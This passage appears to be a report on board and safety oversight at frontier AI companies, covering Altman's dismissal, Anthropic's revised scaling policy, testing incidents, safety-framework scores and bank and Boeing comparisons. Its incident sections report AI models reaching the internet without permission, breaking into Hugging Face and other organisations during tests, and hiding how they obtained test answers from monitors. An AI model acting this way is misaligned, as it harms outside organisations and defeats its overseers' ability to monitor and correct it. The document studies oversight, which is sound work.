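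After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. According to Stokel-Walker, the firm found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about AI safety. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It also criticised them for acting without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The two directors who supervised it, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back.

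Trust and safety are harder to separate than the review implies. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions. Directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about it, even when they don't disagree with him about any particular model.

Still, the finding counts against the popular account that the board dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous model. The board's defeat is therefore only weak evidence about what would happen if directors did try to stop one, since some of the staff who supported Altman might then have sided with the directors.

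### How a lawful decision lost

The board reversed its decision after employees threatened to leave, without a court ruling or shareholder vote. The directors could fire Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement, and most of OpenAI's value lay in what its researchers knew. The threat was believable because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology, so the researchers could have continued much the same work there. The directors would have been left in charge of a company with few employees and no obvious way to pay for its next model.

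Employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many employees probably also admired Altman or feared for the company, and their letter can't show how much each motive mattered.

The board did little to win employees over. Directors had a year of evidence from Sutskever but gave employees almost none of it. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever, who had started the case against Altman, signed the letter asking for Altman's return.

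The board had a reason to keep its plan secret, because Altman could have organised resistance sooner if he had known what was coming. He still organised it within a weekend, and by then the board had no time to prepare. It needed a successor whom staff would accept, a written explanation it could safely give them, and some idea of what Microsoft would do. According to WilmerHale, the directors hadn't expected to destabilise the company. They had planned for the vote but not for what would follow, though a better-prepared board might still have lost.

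### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It removed that language in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was the collective action problem, since it would fall behind less careful developers if it paused alone.

The old promise was never as firm as it sounded, because the policy's footnotes contained an exception, according to GovAI. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version, written before the rule disappeared, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.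 In return, Anthropic would press the American government to regulate. GovAI's analysts think Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the promise was binding.

Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the directors must have approved this one unless the company broke its own procedure. There appears to be no public record of how they voted or what the trustees advised. The trust had not yet appointed a majority of the board, so the directors it had chosen couldn't have blocked the change by themselves.

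Anthropic changed its policy in the same month that it said it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic no longer promises to make that case, and the new policy has a single, much higher threshold, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

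This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rule to get a particular model past it. The company had found that Opus 4.6 was below the old threshold, and it kept all its existing safeguards. But a director asked to approve the change should have wanted to know which of the next two or three models the old rule would have affected.

Critics reply that a company isn't bound by a limit it can rewrite. They argue that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the most reason to change the promise. If Anthropic's leaders can drop the promise whenever they decide circumstances have changed, outsiders can count on a pause only when those leaders would have chosen one anyway.

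The best defence of the change is that the alternatives were worse. GovAI describes two: Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause. Using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that each model added little risk, even when that was false. GovAI's analysts first reacted badly to the change, but came to prefer openness about it to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

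Anthropic was right to be open about the change, but the critics are right that it weakened the promise, since the company could remove the limit without anyone outside agreeing. GovAI suggests commitments that wouldn't have required Anthropic to stop alone, such as board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability, or minimum spending on its safety goals. Anthropic could also have required a six-month delay before any loosening of the policy took effect, so that it couldn't rewrite a rule to suit a model that was nearly finished.

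Events in August were a small test of the collective-action argument. On 14 August, Anthropic said its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. Four days later, OpenAI announced it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It released Astra on 3 September.

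A leading company can evidently pause part of its training for two weeks and stay near the front. This is much weaker evidence about a pause of many months, which was the subject of the argument. Still, "we would fall behind" is too vague a reason for a board to accept, and directors should ask how long the pause would last and how far behind the company would fall.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

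OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models communicating without permission and reaching the internet when they shouldn't |
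| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after an internal service fails. The leaders in charge don't know the significance of what the team saw in May, and testing soon resumes |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
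| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |

OpenAI had much of the information it needed by the end of May, but the leaders making decisions in July didn't have it. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the failed service. OpenAI later acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and fixing security weaknesses was a natural response to that. Leaders who had the information from May might also have asked why the models kept looking for weaknesses.

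OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved at least some of its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

A more serious allegation came on 29 September. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives about poor monitoring during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release models on time. The employees were anonymous, but the newspaper had seen the messages. If the report is right, better escalation rules would not have been enough, because the warning reached top executives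 and they put the release schedule first.

### What OpenAI's safety committee knew

OpenAI (2026) said in July that it was regularly briefing the SSC on its new controls and that the committee was overseeing the review. It hasn't said whether the committee knew about the events of May and June. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, also found no answer, and no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone specifically to help it oversee the company.

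The committee's power to halt a release was little use here because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Part-time directors also can't object to a test they haven't heard about. If the leaders handling the July incident didn't understand what their colleagues had seen, they couldn't have explained it to the directors in a briefing.

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, within about a day of discovering it. But its first account left out the warnings from May and June, and Brockman avoided reporters' questions two days later, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The warnings became public in a technical report on 26 August. By then, 15 state attorneys general had asked for more information and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, as CyberScoop reported.

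OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders investigate. It gave two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 records of the models' actions and reasoning. The groups found that the models could already produce answers to the test and were mostly trying to hide how they had got them. This changed the public understanding of the attack, because OpenAI had said in July that the models were looking for the answers.

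However, OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, which was after staff had let the test continue in June and after the leaders had dealt with the failed service. OpenAI's own report covers the earlier weeks, but as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out, it includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The public therefore has no independent account of why people let the models continue, although it has a detailed one of why the models misbehaved. The SSC should commission the missing account, because the directors are responsible for judging the people involved.

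OpenAI then stopped some research, put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to safety work. It is unclear how much of this was a response to Hugging Face, because OpenAI was also worried about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

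On 27 June, staff looked at an alert and decided they didn't need to stop. The most useful change since then may be that, for the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the person who wants to continue has to make the case. Whether the rule lasts will depend on what happens to the first engineer who stops an expensive training run over a false alert.

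The dismissals in autumn won't have reassured that engineer. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers who later wrote to the SSC, had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI answered their letter with an internal memo and a public statement. The dismissals may have been unrelated to what the researchers found, but the SSC shouldn't rely on management's word for that.

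### How the incidents at Anthropic and Meta came to light

Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. It searched the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had got into the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic announced this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that no one at Anthropic had noticed the intrusions when they happened earlier in the year. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed either, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported a fourth case by September.

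Anthropic was right to search old records and publish the embarrassing results, but it could have run the search months earlier. It also conducted the review with Irregular, the outside firm that had been running the tests. Irregular knew the systems best but had a reason to downplay its own mistake.

Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August and attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). There seems to be no public account of what Meta's directors learned or did, or of what Anthropic told its board and trust. Anthropic's trustees may well have heard, since they receive regular briefings, but Meta's directors have no comparable published right to be told.

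On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents, both of which outside testers had found. One was at Irregular and the other was at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after a test began, contained the problem within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August. Someone at the institute was watching the test while it ran, which probably explains why it needed days when Anthropic needed months.

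The companies emphasised Irregular's mistake. Irregular replied that no model had escaped from a secure test environment and that it had no open issues, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Both may be true, but a company that hires a tester is still responsible for checking that the test is sealed off. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, which a shared checklist might have caught. Because three companies used the same tester, one firm's error affected all of them. A board should ask which other suppliers its company shares with its competitors.

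### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of model training, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought researchers at both companies could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would otherwise move faster.

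Coxon had little to gain financially. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He offered less evidence about Anthropic's leaders than the headlines suggested. He had worked there for only four months and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure "skip steps in the oversight process".

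Responding to Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Dario Amodei also sided with Coxon on most points, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), but the plan he published was for Anthropic to carry on developing AI.

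Anthropic's leaders therefore know about the warning, and they accept most of it. They have decided to continue for much the same reason they gave in February for dropping the promise to pause. A better reporting channel wouldn't change that decision. Only someone with the power to overrule them could change it, and the trust has given no public sign that it wants to.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, complained about its management. He had quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Robinson was much better placed than Coxon to see how safety evidence reached leaders, and his criticism fits with the dismissed researchers' claim that colleagues were afraid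 to speak. OpenAI's reply also has some support, since it had paused training in August and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can slow down for a dangerous model and still discourage people from reporting one.

Other senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. People change jobs for many reasons, so these departures are weak evidence about leadership unless the people who left explain why. Directors on the SSC could ask them privately in exit interviews.

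### The tests nobody hears about

These cases became public because they were dramatic. Successful oversight may go unreported, as when a chief executive quietly drops a plan after a director asks a hard question. Zico Kolter wouldn't discuss the SSC's record with a reporter in 2025, but he testified under oath in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain. The committee's requests for more information had also held up a release at other times.

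The public might still not know this without the lawsuit. It makes the SSC look much stronger than the Hugging Face incident does, though Kolter didn't say in his answer which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. Management accepted the two requests, so they don't show what would happen if Altman refused one.

Failures that nobody noticed are missing from the record too. Anthropic's intrusions went unnoticed for months, and probably would have remained so if OpenAI had said nothing. A company with no disclosed incidents may have tested its models carefully, or may never have searched its records. So nobody can use these cases to work out how often oversight fails. Nobody can use them to rank the companies by safety either, because a ranking by number of disclosures would put the companies that searched most thoroughly last.

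The cases also aren't independent. OpenAI appears in two of them, several of the testing incidents came from one firm's mistake, and Anthropic's search followed OpenAI's announcement. We can't know how November 2023 would have gone if OpenAI's board had explained itself, or how February 2026 would have gone if the trust had already controlled most of Anthropic's board.

Companies could supply some of the missing evidence. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring requires it to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain calls for that report to include when and how the SSC has delayed a model or required a safeguard. OpenAI could give the dates, the type of risk and whether management had objected without disclosing the technical details. Kolter has already disclosed some of this information in court, so confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold the rest.

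## Do safety committees and risk controls make companies safer?

Nobody has shown that a board safety committee makes an AI company safer. There are good records of which companies have promised one, but only patchy evidence that the committees do their job and almost none that they prevent harm. Researchers have studied banks for much longer, and their results suggest that creating a committee changes little by itself, while giving risk managers real power may help.

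Evidence that a company has a safety committee does not show that the committee is active or that it makes the company safer. The committee may rarely meet, or it may meet every month and read every report but still miss the flaw that causes an accident. Even when a company has a diligent committee and no accidents, the committee may not be the reason, because the company may already have been careful before creating it.

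### What companies have put in writing

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, first published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025. Its researchers assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks and ignored everything else the companies had published. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

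Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table breaks down the governance scores of the six companies that later signed the White House accord.

| Part of governance | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia | xAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% | 28% | 44% | 21% | 30% | 13% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 39% | 48% | 35% | 4% | 21% | 14% |
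| Audit | 20% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Board and other oversight | 20% | 50% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Culture | 10% | 63% | 20% | 37% | 58% | 3% | 12% |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 53% | 37% | 37% | 33% | 28% |
| **Governance score** | | **49%** | **35%** | **23%** | **16%** | **15%** | **12%** |

The other six companies' governance scores were 38% for G42, 25% for Microsoft, 21% for Amazon, 18% for Naver, 10% for Magic and 7% for Cohere. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, so G42's second place deserves some caution.

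These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding. A company that copied the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance. SaferAI's researchers suggest that AI companies haven't adopted good governance practices that already exist in banking, aviation and nuclear power, whereas good ways of measuring AI risk may not exist yet. Governance therefore seems easier to improve than risk measurement, provided those practices work at AI companies.

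### How a framework can score 90% and 0% for oversight

OpenAI scored 90% on whether its board has a committee that oversees decisions about risk, because its Preparedness Framework promises that the Safety and Security Committee can see the company's safety processes, demand reports and review decisions. It scored 0% on whether any governing body outside the board also provides oversight, because the framework mentions none. The two criteria have equal weight, so OpenAI got 45% for oversight.

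The committee therefore adds nine percentage points to OpenAI's governance score and just over two to its overall score. OpenAI scored 0% for internal audit, for an executive risk officer and for a risk committee of managers. Anthropic got a similar mark for oversight, but with the opposite split. Its board, which had no risk committee in the framework, scored 25%, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust scored 75%.

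OpenAI scored 90% for a written promise, and would have scored the same whether the SSC met every week or had never met. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90% and 0% on these two criteria. The 0% is easy to misread too, since few well-run companies in any industry have a second body above the board. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general give the SSC much of its power, but they aren't in the framework, so they added nothing to its score.

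The scores also go out of date. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company dropped its promise to pause and before its board's safety and risk committee became publicly known. Google DeepMind lost marks when its revised framework replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet as often as before, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework which body to ask about.

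### Where the AI Safety Index agrees

For the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which included safety tests, incidents and research as well as written frameworks. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI got an F.

The index and SaferAI's evaluation both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Both found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds and that some had weakened their promises. Neither could establish who at Google DeepMind has the authority to stop a release. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

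This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The index's own experts graded the safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so an error in how SaferAI read a framework could affect both assessments.

The two also define governance differently. Three of the index's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. Anthropic's B and OpenAI's C are therefore weak evidence about their board committees. The index ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta, while SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. The rankings differ because Meta made more explicit promises and the index also gives credit for research and testing.

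The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI development, and two of its indicators reflect that position. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could have excellent safety controls and still do badly on both. These indicators have only a small effect on the overall grades, but they are a reason to read the reviewers' comments as well as the grades.

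### What experts wanted in 2023

Many of SaferAI's criteria include practices that experts had broadly supported in an earlier survey. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists to rate 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks). Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 replied, answering on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

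| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 1.9 |
| Have outsiders audit models | 1.8 |
| Have a board risk committee | 1.4 |
| Have a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Have an internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 1.0 |
| Average of all 50 practices | 1.39 |

The experts supported board risk committees and internal audit, but no more than the typical item on the list. They supported direct checks of the models more strongly. At the time, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that the leading companies had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

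Half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and on average they agreed with the proposals more than the academics did. Perhaps people close to the technology saw a greater need for controls. The researchers also suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement. A proposal for a committee is easy to agree with when it doesn't specify how much power the committee would have.

The survey didn't ask people why they held their views, and the researchers acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew. They suggested that future surveys include people from aviation and nuclear power, who could better judge whether such committees work. The survey also came six months before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, so respondents hadn't yet seen a board use its powers and lose. The survey is a useful record of what specialists thought sensible in spring 2023, but it isn't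 evidence that the practices reduce harm.

### Do the controls work in practice?

xAI shows how far a document can differ from what a company does. It scored 58% for culture in SaferAI's evaluation, second only to Anthropic among the twelve, partly because it promised to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

xAI also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing test results. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the model's hacking results exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out.

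Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy, according to the index, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. Employees deciding whether to report a problem will probably pay more attention to how the company treated the last person who spoke up than to the policy.

A control can also operate too late. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside tests related to internal deployment, and it said testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Those tests could still protect customers, but not OpenAI itself, because its staff were already using the model.

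The best evidence of a committee at work is still Zico Kolter's testimony about the two delays the SSC requested, but it doesn't show whether the delays made anyone safer.

Outside evaluators could help, but all twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with the evaluators' findings. Some companies may well avoid interfering anyway, but without the promise, readers can't know whether a favourable report was changed from the evaluator's original.

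Measuring whether safety committees and risk controls reduce harm is harder still. There are only a few frontier AI companies, their models and rules change every few months, and the disasters they most want to prevent haven't happened. There are more banks, and they lose money often enough for researchers to compare them.

### Banks with powerful risk managers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest listed American companies that own banks. They combined six measures of each company's chief risk officer and board-level risk committee into one index of how strong its risk management was. Companies scored higher for features such as frequent meetings and directors with financial experience.

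Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with a high risk management index in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer of the mortgage securities that soon collapsed in value and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The journal version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* extended the analysis to 1995–2010 and found that banks with a higher index in one year tended to have lower tail risk (smaller losses on their worst days) and higher returns on their assets afterwards.

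This is encouraging, but the controls may not have caused the lower risk. A cautious chief executive might both avoid risky mortgages and hire a powerful risk officer. The opposite bias is also possible. If banks strengthen their controls after a bad loss, strong controls will seem to go with high risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by comparing each bank with itself over time and accounting for its earlier risk. They also used changes in risk management at similar banks to predict changes at the bank itself. This method works only if changes at other banks affect the bank's risk solely through its own controls. A warning from regulators could break this condition by leading every bank to strengthen its risk team and cut risky lending in the same year.

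Hines and Peters (2015) were less hopeful about risk committees. They studied financial institutions that voluntarily created one between 1994 and 2008 and judged the effect largely symbolic, according to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019). The effects of voluntary committees are hard to interpret for the same reason as those of voluntary risk officers. A bank might create a committee to reassure investors without meaning to change anything, or because it knows trouble is coming.

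### When the law required a committee

When a law requires banks to have a risk committee, researchers can separate the committee's effect from a bank's reasons for wanting one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. The committee had to have an independent chair, meet at least every quarter and include at least one member with experience of managing risk.

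Balasubramanyan and colleagues used the law as a natural experiment, comparing banks that it forced to change with banks that already complied. The study covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. If swings in share prices fell by 20% in both groups, for example, the new committees would explain none of the fall, because banks that already had committees saw the same drop.

The study also compared banks just above each size limit with banks just below it, which should otherwise be similar. Neither method showed that a committee reduced risk, measured by either everyday swings in the share price or losses on the worst days. Risk fell after the law passed, but the committees didn't explain the drop. One method gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased risk.

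That last result may not be a fluke. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite work by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to take chances. The same thing could happen at an AI company if its researchers came to think of danger as the safety committee's problem.

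In the Dodd-Frank study, the researchers could check who chaired a committee and how often it met, but not whether its members understood risk. Most of the years after the law were calm for banks, so a committee that mattered only in a crisis would have appeared to have no effect.

The Dodd-Frank results are also compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's. Ellul and Yerramilli defined a committee so broadly that every bank in their sample had one, so they were comparing strong risk management with weak. Balasubramanyan and colleagues mostly tested whether having a committee made a difference. The most likely explanation is that a committee does little unless its members and the risk officer have expertise and influence. But the evidence that strong risk management helps is less secure than the Dodd-Frank evidence, because no law required it at some banks and not others.

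A board's practices may matter more than its committees. *Risk governance*, a later study of American banks, found that banks whose boards adopted risk appetite practices, such as deciding how much risk to accept, performed better. The practices were also strongly associated with tail risk. This fits the case for making AI companies' boards agree on limits in advance, but well-run banks may simply be more likely to adopt them.

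Some of this carries over to AI, since the difference between a committee's name and its power should matter in any company. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Banks already had regulators, auditors and rules on how much capital to hold, so one more committee may have added little, and an AI company with fewer checks could gain more. But it could also gain less, because its directors have much poorer measurements than bank directors, who can study decades of losses. Many of those losses also fall on the bank's own shareholders, while the people most at risk from an AI catastrophe may own no shares in the company.

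The board committees promised in the White House accord will create a small natural experiment, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees. Six companies are too few for statistical analysis, but if each recorded now how long a serious warning takes to reach a director, outsiders could later see whether the new committees had made a difference.

### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing is a closer comparison in one respect, because its failures killed people who had no say in how it was run. Its board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, five months after the second 737 MAX crash. In 2021, when the directors settled the shareholders' lawsuit over their oversight, Boeing also agreed to add a director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety.

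On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off, though nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to allow repairs without recording it. When they put it back, they left out the four bolts that secure it. The investigators blamed Boeing for not giving its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

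The safety committee had existed for more than four years by then, so having one clearly isn't enough to prevent accidents. It may have prevented others, but we can't tell without a comparable company that had no committee. Boeing also created the committee because the company was already in trouble, so simply comparing accidents at companies with and without safety committees would make the committees look less effective than they are.

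An expert panel appointed by the American aviation regulator spent about a year reviewing Boeing's safety culture and reported in February 2024 that it had found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company. Directors who heard mainly from senior managers could therefore have received a sincere but inaccurate account of safety in the factory. Directors can't inspect the work themselves, but they can ask how often workers remove parts without recording it, and who outside the production team has counted these cases.

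This part of the comparison applies well to frontier AI companies. As in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the useful information was far below board level, and having a safety committee at the top was not enough to get it to the board.

Other parts of the comparison with Boeing fit less well, mostly to AI companies' disadvantage. Boeing builds the same aircraft for years and can count faults per thousand flights, whereas an AI company may replace its main model within months. Boeing also needs a regulator's approval before a new type of aircraft can carry passengers. But an AI company can switch off a model it hosts within hours, while an airline has to ground and inspect each aircraft.

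Boeing's directors learned why the door plug came off because an independent agency had the power to question workers and examine records. No American agency appears to have comparable powers over AI incidents. Until one does, an AI company's safety committee will have to commission such investigations itself, and it will need enough independence from management to publish the findings.

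## How should oversight change as staff and research grow?

Oversight should get stronger when a company's models become more dangerous or its research speeds up, even if the company hires nobody. Hiring matters too, because a chief executive who once knew about every experiment eventually can't keep track of them all. But AI now does much of the research at the leading companies, so the number of employees is a poor guide to how much there is to oversee.

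*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites estimates from 2024 that the computing power used to train models was growing four- to fivefold a year, with a major release about every 110 days. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best model's score on a broad capability index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. This acceleration came at about the time companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

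Information about staff is less complete. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, and 394 of its employees have since signed a petition to pace frontier development, according to Korbak and colleagues. David Robinson, who quit in the autumn, wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a regular count of its safety staff. OpenAI moved people to safety work in August and dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, but outsiders can't tell from this whether its safety staff have kept up with its research. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

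The best outside evidence on AI-run research comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled in speed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the estimate is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

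### Why headcount is a poor guide

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, and runs 1,000 experiments a week. Two years later it has 2,000 employees, 200 of them in safety, and AI agents have raised the number of experiments to 10,000 a week.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Safety staff | 100 | 200 |
| Safety staff as a share of employees | 10% | 10% |
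| Experiments a week | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Experiments per safety employee | 10 | 50 |

Each safety employee now has five times as much to watch, but a director who followed only the share of staff in safety would see no change. The safety staff can use AI too, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. If models do the checking, the board needs evidence that they catch what a careful person would have caught.

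In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing three measures that are better suited to this problem: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the concern behind the first two. Agents now hand dozens of tasks to other agents, and AI could move from helping researchers to making the important choices, such as which line of research to follow. An employee could then be formally responsible for a project that no person had planned.

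Anthropic calculates these numbers itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. Korbak and colleagues recall that Sam Altman promised something similar at OpenAI on 12 September. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to limit it.

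Staff numbers still matter for communication. Five teams make 10 pairs that might need to warn each other, and 20 teams make 190. OpenAI's leaders resumed testing in July without understanding what another team had seen in May. Gaps like this appear when people can no longer rely on casual conversation to learn what other teams know. Well before it has 20 teams, a company should therefore write down who must tell whom about a warning.

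### From a small laboratory to a listed company

A small laboratory can't support a risk department, an audit team and a board committee, and it doesn't need all of them while its models are weak. The table shows what oversight would suit each stage and how far companies had got by early December 2026.

| Stage | What to add | Practice or proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | One named person who can stop a training run, and cheap tests for danger | Anthropic has a named officer; the tests are a METR proposal |
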